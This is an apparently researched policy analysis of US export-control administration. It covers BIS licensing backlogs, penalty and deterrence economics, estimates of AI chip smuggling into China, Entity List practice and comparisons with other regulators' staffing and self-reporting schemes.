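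A 2024 rule that removed many licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom should have helped. Applications for the two countries fell by about half in the first three months of 2025, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). If applications overall fell by 15%, an office with unchanged capacity would have used the slack to catch up. But the average processing time stayed at about 60 days, which suggests that the bureau's capacity or willingness to decide cases fell at least as fast as demand.

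#### One person's signature

Under secretaries have rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the regulations define a role for them only in appeals. Several people told Bloomberg that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and he has a computer system that lets him block any of them. Some said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well.

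About 30,500 applications a year come to 122 per working day. If Kessler spent three minutes checking each one, the checks would take about six hours a day. This is an upper estimate, because Kessler may well approve most of them without reading them. But a stage with one decision-maker behaves like the single officer in the table above, so hiring more licensing officers would only lengthen the queue of applications waiting for Kessler.

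Kessler tells companies that complain about delays to simply call to get a licence approved, according to several people in the same article. Calling helps that company by moving its application ahead of others, but it does not reduce the total waiting time.

The person who defended the bureau told Bloomberg that the accounts of Lutnick's involvement were false and that tighter control by the leadership had not caused a backlog. The administration also presents closer scrutiny as a correction. Kessler told Congress that officials under the previous administration were rubber-stamping licences, even for companies on the Entity List. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for such companies, while the bureau granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Some of the delay may therefore result from more careful decisions. However, the under secretary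 would not need the power to stop routine cases in order for the bureau to review sensitive ones more closely.

Delays also add to the workload, because exporters who cannot see the status of their applications tend to ask about it. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, 15% more than the year before, though many of these may have concerned new rules.

### What exporters report

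Two industry surveys provide some of the information missing from the official average. CSIS ran one between January and March 2026, asking each company's head of trade compliance for a single response. It received 41 responses and excluded ten that did not go past the opening questions. Of the remaining 31 firms, about two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry and 94% had more than 500 employees.

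In the survey, 56% of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, and 33% reported averages above 300. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. These shares all fit a total of 27 responses, so the 56% represents about 15 firms. Three trade associations that lobby on export controls distributed the questionnaire, and companies with a grievance had more reason to fill it in. CSIS acknowledges both problems, and it could not check the answers.

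The survey covers only fifteen large firms exporting sensitive chips, so it cannot show that the typical application takes six months. Thousands of other applications could go through in weeks. The survey is better evidence of where applications get stuck. Some respondents waited a long time before BIS assigned an officer, which is what a shortage of officers would produce. Others said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, stopped at final approval pending guidance from the leadership. The median firm that named China as a main market reported 210 days. The median for the other firms was 135 days, still more than twice the official average, though there were only seven of them.

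Chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, before the shutdown, according to figures that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members and TTNews reported. China policy cannot easily explain a delay in sales to Canada. Bloomberg's source inside or close to the bureau countered that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the sample consists of unusually sensitive sales.

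The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, ran a quick survey in July 2026 and received 31 responses. Zheng reports the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. Two-thirds of the companies had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most (56%) said comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

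As the title suggests, the council was advocating a position, and its members do business in the country where holds are most likely. The survey also counts companies with at least one old application rather than measuring the share of applications that are old. But it includes undecided applications, which the BIS average excludes by definition.

Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. If so, BIS's figures imply that most of the increase had happened by the end of 2024.

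### A deadline without the staff to meet it

In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*. The bill would write into law the 90-day limit for BIS to decide applications, require regular reports to Congress and have GAO audit the review process, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The reports could supply the missing figures on pending cases, but the deadline would not add reviewers.

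Meanwhile the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given itself more applications to review. Its rule on remote use of chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Data centres abroad that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The rule took effect on publication, 19 November, so their deadline falls in mid-February 2027. An operator that took a month to prepare its application and then waited the average 62 days would miss it. The shared deadline also bunches these applications together, which lengthens the queue more than the same number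 spread over a year would.

For decades, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before they start to make a chemical that is new to the US market. The law also sets a deadline for the agency's review. Until 2016, a company could begin production if the EPA had not acted by that deadline.

Congress reversed that default in June 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on the risk of every new chemical, and production cannot start until it does. The agency still has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting. By adding a formal finding to each notification, the reform raised *s* in the queueing formula, so the workload would grow even if the number of notifications did not.

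A queue formed within months, and by early 2017 more than 600 new chemicals were waiting for EPA review. That August the agency announced that it had cleared the backlog, but it kept missing the 90-day deadline. EPA officials told GAO, for an audit published in 2023, that the agency typically finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews on time from 2017 to 2022. In May 2025 the EPA counted more than 500 new chemicals past the legal time limit and said it would add over 130 specialists to the office that handles both chemicals and pesticides.

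Auditors found the same weakness at the EPA's chemicals office as at BIS. The EPA's inspector general warned in 2020 that the office had not worked out how many people its new duties required, and GAO concluded in 2023 that gaps in workforce planning had contributed to the missed deadlines.

At both agencies, the burden of delay also falls on the applicant by default. The EPA's experience is a bad sign for the Meeks–Issa bill, because the EPA had both a statutory deadline and a financial penalty for missing it, and BIS has neither. Faster drug reviews in the United States, by contrast, came with industry fees that paid for more reviewers.

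The EPA's queue followed directly from a new legal duty, whereas part of the BIS queue comes from its leaders' decisions to pause, hold or personally check applications. BIS could end these practices without hiring anyone.

The old chemicals law made a shortage of reviewers much harder to see, because a chemical that nobody at the EPA had found time to examine properly could go into production on day 91 without appearing in any backlog.

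## What enforcement achieves with few investigators

A shortage of investigators is even harder to see than a shortage of licensing officers, because violations that nobody looks for don't create a backlog. Fines and arrests reflect only the violations an agency has found. A better test of enforcement is whether a company considering an illegal sale expects to end up worse off.

### What an illegal sale costs on average

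In the standard economic model, deterrence is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. The maximum civil fine under US export law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, as Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reported. The larger of the two applies. If *V* is the value of a sale, *m* the seller's margin and *p* the chance of being caught, a company that cares only about money will break the law when

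$$mV > p \cdot 2V, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{m}{2}$$

At a margin of 30%, the threshold is 15%. A $10 million sale earns $3 million and risks a fine of $20 million. If one sale in ten leads to a fine, the company pays an average of $2 million per sale and comes out $1 million ahead. If one in five does, it loses an average of $1 million per sale. This assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum fine and that the company keeps its profit. Here *p* is the probability that someone notices the sale and that BIS then proves the violation and collects the money.

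Small sales are riskier, because below about $187,000 the fixed amount exceeds twice the sale's value. A $100,000 sale at the same margin loses money on average once the chance of a fine passes 8%.

David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, thinks the limits are too low to deter violations. Violations of the separate law on military exports can cost up to $1.2 million each.

Wilful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but the manager who signs the papers cannot pass a prison term on to the company, and usually receives only a small part of the profit. The threat of prison is much weaker for someone who lives in a country that will not extradite them.

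BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from trading in goods under US export controls. If the lost business is worth *L*, the threshold becomes

$$p = \frac{mV}{2V + L}$$

If the company in the example earns $25 million a year from such goods and would lose three years of those earnings, the threshold falls from 15% to about 3%. A shell company set up to make one purchase has an *L* close to zero and may have no assets left to fine.

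The fines that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposes vary widely. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists ten companies that agreed to civil fines for export violations, and gives the value of the goods for eight of them. The last column uses the 30% margin from the example because the companies' real margins are unknown.

| Company | Value of goods | Civil fine | Fine as a multiple of value | Chance of a fine at which the sale stops paying |
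|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 0.03 | none: it pays even if a fine is certain |
| Integra Technologies | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 | 61% |
| Andritz | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 0.5 | 60% |
| Unicat | $391,000 | $391,000 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Indium Corporation | $97,000 | $180,000 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | 14% |
| LuminUltra | $34,000 | $685,000 | 20 | 1.5% |
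| Haas Automation | $29,000 | $1.5 million | 51 | 0.6% |

BIS reduces fines for companies that report themselves, as GlobalFoundries did, so the GlobalFoundries row does not show what the fine for a concealed sale would have been. Still, apart from Cadence, the companies with the largest sales paid the smallest fines relative to their sales. None of the ten lost its export privileges. BIS included three-year denials in its settlements with Unicat and LuminUltra but suspended both.

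### What BIS did in 2025

BIS reported about $324 million in penalties for calendar 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. The bureau calls this an 18-fold increase, though its rounded figures work out to about 20-fold. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. Indictments rose less, from 112 to 162.

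In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed 53 administrative actions. Companies agreed to pay fines in ten of them, and the rest carried no fine. Most of the rest were denial orders, including 29 against people already convicted of crimes, often smuggling guns to Mexico. Others renewed bans on Russian airlines that fly American-made aircraft.

The bureau's investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions, with prison terms totalling 2,668 months, or about three and a half years per conviction. Some of the cases had little to do with technology. One defendant smuggled drones to Mexico to help drug traffickers, and another filed false papers for an operation that exported stolen cars. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

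BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries that year, 22% more than in 2023. Only 54 took place before the bureau issued a licence, so nearly all could reveal a diversion only after the goods had left. Officers posted to US embassies and consulates carried out about 88%. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad. If it had about as many in 2025, each made around 65 checks a year, on top of any other work. A check on a machine tool may take one visit, but checking a data-centre operator that owns tens of thousands of chips means counting servers at several sites, and the operator can move the servers the week after.

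Three cases account for most of the attention that enforcement has received.

Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. It supplied Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. BIS found that Cadence knew or had reason to know of the violations, and linked the customer to China's nuclear weapons programme. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million. BIS suspended half of it until the company paid its criminal penalty, and required two internal audits.

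In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS described the sum as the statutory maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions and so implies shipments worth about $126 million.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who sat on its board, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. BIS agents co-led the investigation. These are allegations, and prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025.

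### Why fines can grow faster than the staff

Because the maximum fine rises with the value of the sale, one case about expensive equipment can bring a larger penalty than hundreds of cases about spare parts combined. Cadence paid 88% of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in fiscal 2025. The other nine companies together agreed to pay $12.8 million, not far above the $10 million in 2024.

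Cadence also accounts for much of the increase in criminal penalties. The Justice Department put Cadence's at nearly $118 million. If BIS counted the company's civil and criminal penalties in full, Cadence accounted for about two-thirds of the $324 million, although credits between the two agencies reduced what it had to pay to about $140 million. Without Cadence, total penalties would still have risen about sevenfold.

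The same thing happened in 2026. Kessler testified in July that administrative penalties were already double those of 2025, and the Applied Materials penalty alone accounts for the doubling. A settlement with Bosch added $36 million.

Fines also arrive long after the work behind them. Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions and trade risks, described the early 2026 penalties as the result of long-running investigations. Almost all of them concerned sales to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. Agents began these cases years before the current leadership took office, and people who joined in 2026 had little to do with them. A bureau that lost investigators could therefore report record fines for several years before the loss became visible.

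Results also depend on how hard the leadership pushes. Kessler calls earlier penalties "anemic", and deciding to seek the maximum takes no more agents than deciding to settle for half. Large American companies are also comparatively easy to fine, since they keep records, have assets within reach and want to stay on good terms with the government.

Slow licensing may have caused some of the violations. According to Kharon, a company in one of the SMIC cases worried about delay and did not wait for the licence it needed. This is only one case, but it suggests that saving on licensing staff can create work for a bureau's investigators.

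Larger fines help deter violations because they raise the penalty for being caught, and other companies read about them. But the chance of being caught depends on how many leads agents can follow, and Kessler told the same hearing that agents have more leads than they can handle, leaving enforcement "spread too thin". CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen. Teaching companies the rules prevents accidental violations, but it is easy to drop because it produces no headline figure.

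### How many chips reach China

The Super Micro case could mean that BIS and its partners catch the biggest smugglers, or that smuggling is so common that they were bound to find a big one. Deciding between these readings requires an estimate of undetected violations.

The most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that, through the end of 2025, smugglers moved in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

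Epoch AI approached the number from two sides:

- **Diversion.** It added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or chips that might not have arrived. It then scaled the result up for cases nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
- **Resale.** It multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year), and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median was 700,000.

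The diversion method depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% about 2.8 million. No evidence from chip smuggling itself shows where in that range the true rate falls.

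Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and the Megaspeed case is disputed. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request in late 2025, and the auditors could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company had imported (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

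Other estimates are in the same region:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The oldest of the three estimates of chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper simulated two smuggling routes, small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies that serve as fronts. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed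 part of its resale model from the same paper.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The gap is not proof of smuggling, because customs figures for the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. It also covers only one route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace others, including purchases by universities.

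The numbers may still rise. In November 2026 Grunewald cited a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Its sources were two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips were among Megaspeed's own purchases. In his Senate testimony in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

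These estimates make fines look like a weak deterrent. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys chips for $10 million and sells them for $15 million breaks even on average if the chance of paying a $20 million fine is 25%. One who sells them for $20 million breaks even at 50%. Epoch AI assumes a 25% chance that anyone, including journalists, detects the smuggling, so the chance of a fine must be lower. Civil fines alone would not stop this trade. Stopping it would also take prison sentences and the seizure of goods, and both require investigators.

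A few simple checks could have raised the odds of detection. Grunewald points out that the servers in the Super Micro case, which reportedly went to a Bangkok firm, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has a few hundred. McGuire writes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and went on to buy billions of dollars of chips. An analyst assigned to look could have noticed either fact from a desk.

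### The Entity List slows down

Adding companies to the Entity List is one of the few ways a small bureau can act against many suspects. The bureau needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US interests, a much lower standard than proof in court, and every exporter must then comply with the listing. The list quickly becomes less effective if the bureau doesn't update it, because a smuggler can replace a listed company with a new one.

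BIS presented the 142 parties it added in 2025 as an achievement. The additions stopped that October, and neither BIS's annual report nor Kessler's July testimony gives a reason. In a letter to the department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren asked whether the committee that chooses the names was still meeting.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). In the same filing, it listed six other parties in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on its own "do not sell" list in June 2025. McGuire writes that Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other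 Nvidia customers during the 17 months between the two listings.

One of the six was Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. Under the rule that extends listings to affiliates, BIS would not have needed to name a majority-owned subsidiary separately. BIS has extended its suspension of that rule to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Until then, its staff must find and list each subsidiary individually.

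Like the reported refusal to list more than 100 flagged companies, the suspension was a policy choice, part of a trade truce with China. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, reported that the department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite warnings from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. More investigators would have flagged more companies, but the leadership could still have declined to list them.

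### Do more inspectors mean fewer violations?

Ordinary statistics can't easily show whether inspections work, because agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected sites therefore tend to have worse records than others, even if each visit helps. Two studies avoided this problem by examining inspections that officials had assigned at random.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that had been inspected with 409 similar ones that had not. The state's safety agency had chosen the inspected workplaces at random from eligible workplaces in dangerous industries. The study used workers' compensation claims to count injuries. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims afterwards, and the cost of their claims was 26% lower. The study found no sign that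 inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. The experiment roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

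The extra visits in Gujarat missed the worst offenders. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirty. Half of all plants were inspected less than once a year, while the dirtiest could expect up to ten inspections. Using a model, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also estimated that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

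The consequences of a visit also differed. In California, an inspector who finds a hazard can cite the employer and require a repair, and a repaired machine stays safe after the inspector leaves. Gujarat's regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant moderately over the limit had little reason to change after a second or third visit. The experiment raised *p* for plants whose expected penalty was close to zero.

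Neither study measured a change in staff numbers, and neither concerned people who hide goods on purpose. Unlike a factory chimney, smuggled servers can be moved before an inspection. The Californian result also covers only workplaces that inspectors visited, so it leaves out any effect on other employers who feared a visit.

For BIS, the comparison suggests that how much new agents achieve depends heavily on the leads they get and on what happens after they find something. Random visits to data centres would resemble the Gujarat experiment. Visits chosen from trade data, electricity use and company accounts would probably find more. That is a reason to hire analysts along with agents, as the bureau proposes on a small scale in its 2027 request. Companies that fail a check also have to face consequences. If BIS does not list them, doubling the number of checks would change little.

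### Ireland: more staff, larger fines, slow decisions

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has grown quickly and increased its fines even faster, as BIS hopes to do. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The law makes one country's regulator the lead authority for each company operating across the EU. Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and LinkedIn have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a small national office became the main privacy regulator for much of the world's technology industry.

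The commission had about 110 staff at the end of 2018 and nearly 200 at the end of 2022. It imposed its first fine in a cross-border case in December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect, and the amount was only €450,000. Much larger ones followed:

| Company and subject | Case began | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | €450,000 |
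| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | €345 million |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million |
| TikTok, transfers of data to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |

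By May 2025 the commission had issued about €4 billion in fines. The GDPR caps a fine at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, regardless of what the violation earned. A company with €100 billion in turnover risks a €4 billion fine over a practice worth a few million, so even a small chance of being caught should matter to it. The US limit of twice the transaction's value does not have this effect.

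The commission was still slow after it added staff. The LinkedIn case took six years, and the quicker ones in the table took about two. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still undecided. Complex investigations of companies with large legal teams take time at any staffing level, and part of the delay comes from outside the commission. Other countries' regulators can object to a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, settles disputes. The commission had proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the board made it raise the fine. The board also made it fine Meta over data transfers to the United States, for which it had proposed no fine.

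Collecting the money takes even longer. Under Irish law a court must confirm a fine before the commission can collect it, and companies have appealed against most of the large fines, so only a small fraction of the €4 billion had reached the state by 2025. A company that expects to pay in eight years, if at all, has less reason to change its behaviour now. In some decisions the commission also ordered companies to change how they handle data, which may matter more to them than the fine.

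If BIS hired new agents in late 2027 and their largest cases took two to six years, as the Irish commission's did, the penalties would arrive between 2029 and 2033.

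## When regulators rely on what companies report

A regulator with too few inspectors can rely more on what companies report, as the EPA did to a small extent when the Acid Rain Program stretched its staff. But discussions of self-reporting often lump together four practices that need very different amounts of supervision.

| Practice | What the company does | What the regulator still has to do |
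|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Decides which rules apply to its own product or sale | Check some of these decisions afterwards |
| Disclosure of violations | Admits that it broke a rule, usually for a lower penalty | Judge the admission and look for companies that stay silent |
| Incident reporting | Reports events such as crashes, whether or not it broke a rule | Check that reports are complete and look for patterns |
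| Delegation | Carries out the regulator's own checks and signs on its behalf | Supervise the people who sign |

A regulator can examine a disclosure or a crash report, but a company that decides its product is not subject to controls usually sends nothing.

### How exporters decide whether they need a licence

An exporter first compares its product with BIS's control list, which sorts goods by technical features such as a chip's processing power. Products under BIS's authority that match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99, and most of them need no licence. The exporter then checks the destination, screens the buyer against government lists, and asks what the buyer will do with the goods. It applies for a licence only if one of these steps shows that it needs one. Otherwise it ships the goods without prior review by BIS.

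Each step can go wrong. According to NYU's *When Loopholes Create Liability Pitfalls*, many people check only the product and the Entity List and overlook the "catch-all" rules, which can require a licence because of a military end use. In a note on disclosures by universities, the Bureau of Industry and Security described institutions that screened a recipient when they issued the purchase order but not again before shipping. The delay gave the government time to update its lists, and some goods went to parties on the Entity List.

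The Shanghai subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, was involved in 13 transfers of flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to a Beijing plant of SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that the parts were all EAR99 and worth about $2.8 million. The subsidiary allegedly knew who the buyer was but did not realise that a transfer within China could need an American licence.

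A company unsure how to classify a product can ask BIS, but the long wait for an answer encourages companies with waiting customers to decide for themselves.

BIS has stopped taking companies' word for some advanced chips. It presumes that certain chips from designers it has not approved are controlled, unless the factories and packaging firms that handle them show otherwise. The November 2026 rule on remote access also narrows the ways they can show this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption saves investigators time because the company must produce the evidence. Elsewhere, the November rule relies more heavily on companies, because its exemption for American-headquartered buyers replaces licences with exporters' reports. This reduces licensing officers' work, but the reports help enforcement only if someone reads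 them.

### Less help from the bureau

Exporters can follow complicated rules more easily if officials explain them. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for CSIS, found that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. The analysis proposes four steps to keep the resulting burden on companies manageable.

Sheppard Mullin cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants, or to comment on the licence holds of 2025. The published rules can also be out of date. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, but a year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). An exporter who read only the official text would have followed requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce.

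BIS answered more telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the finding, because enquiries also rise when rules become confusing. BIS itself thinks it could do more outreach with more staff. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee, lists outreach among the things that new staff would make possible.

When a regulator cuts guidance, it shifts work to companies and can increase the total. Suppose one official could settle a common question by publishing an answer that takes 40 hours to write. If 200 exporters each pay a lawyer for three hours instead, the lawyers spend 600 hours in total, and some will reach the wrong answer. A large chipmaker can afford these fees much more easily than a small supplier.

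### How many companies disclose violations

BIS encourages companies that find a possible violation to report it. The recent figures for these reports are estimates the bureau made to comply with a law on government paperwork, so they are much less reliable than its licence counts.

| Year | Disclosures a year | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 78 | Count |
| 2005 | 148 | Count |
| 2009 | About 200 | Official's estimate |
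| 2020 and 2023 | 180 | Paperwork estimate |
| 2026 | 660, including tips about others | Paperwork estimate |

The two earliest figures come from Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) data published by Export Law Blog. The 2009 figure comes from an acting head of enforcement quoted in FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS*. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023) gives the number as 180, unchanged from 2020.

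The increase to 660 respondents in *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), probably doesn't reflect more disclosures, because the new figure also covers people who report violations by others. The total time BIS expects respondents to spend rose only from 1,800 hours to 1,870. If 180 companies still take ten hours each, the other 480 respondents account for the remaining 70 hours, or about nine minutes each, which is plausible for an online tip. BIS may therefore still be assuming 180 disclosures a year.

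BIS reported that serious disclosures rose 80% from 2022 to 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spends little staff time on each voluntary disclosure. Its 2020 filing, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations*, estimated ten staff hours for each one. At that rate, 180 disclosures take 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. BIS explained that disclosures save it the time of finding out that a violation exists, and that companies usually send well-organised information. It can then put more staff on violations that nobody has disclosed.

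BIS also saves time by sorting cases by severity. Under the procedure in the bureau's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, companies can report minor violations, such as lost records or unimportant filing errors, in a short statement and bundle them every quarter. BIS responds within 60 days with a warning letter or a letter closing the matter. For serious violations, it recommends that the company review its previous five years of exports. The company first judges which kind of violation it has, but BIS can demand a full account if it suspects something worse.

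Most disclosures end without a fine. In fiscal 2005, 55% of resolved cases ended with a finding of no violation and another 42% with a warning letter, according to an archived version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* page. A former agent told Export Compliance Daily that the great majority still end in warning letters, and that most agents who receive a disclosure "just want to get rid of it".

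### When reporting yourself pays

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard economic account of self-reporting in 1994, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let *F* be the fine for a company that stays silent and gets caught, *p* the chance of being caught, and *r* the fine for a company that reports itself. A company that cares only about money reports when

$$r < pF$$

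The regulator can set *r* just below *pF*. Companies then pay almost the same on average for breaking the law as they would without the scheme, so deterrence barely weakens. The regulator no longer has to find the companies that come forward, so it can spend more time on the others.

The saving from self-reporting depends on the threat of detection. Suppose 100 companies each discover that they have mistakenly made an illegal $5 million sale. The maximum fine is $10 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, so a company that stays silent pays $2 million on average. A company that discloses pays a fine of $1.5 million, so all 100 disclose.

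Now the regulator loses half its investigators, and the chance of being caught falls to 10%. Keeping quiet costs a company $1 million on average, so all the companies keep quiet. The regulator catches ten and fines each $10 million. It records 90% fewer violations and a much higher average fine, which a legislature could easily mistake for success.

The regulator could encourage companies to disclose again by reducing the fine for disclosed violations to $900,000, but that would weaken deterrence. A company that expected to make $1.2 million from a deliberate violation would have lost money before the cuts and would now gain.

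Three companies disclosed violations to BIS and still paid fines, which shows how high the threshold can be. The last column shows each fine as a share of twice the value of the goods, which is roughly the legal maximum.

| Company | Value of goods | Fine after disclosure | Chance of being caught above which disclosing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 1.5% |
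| Integra Technologies | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 25% |
| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 27% |

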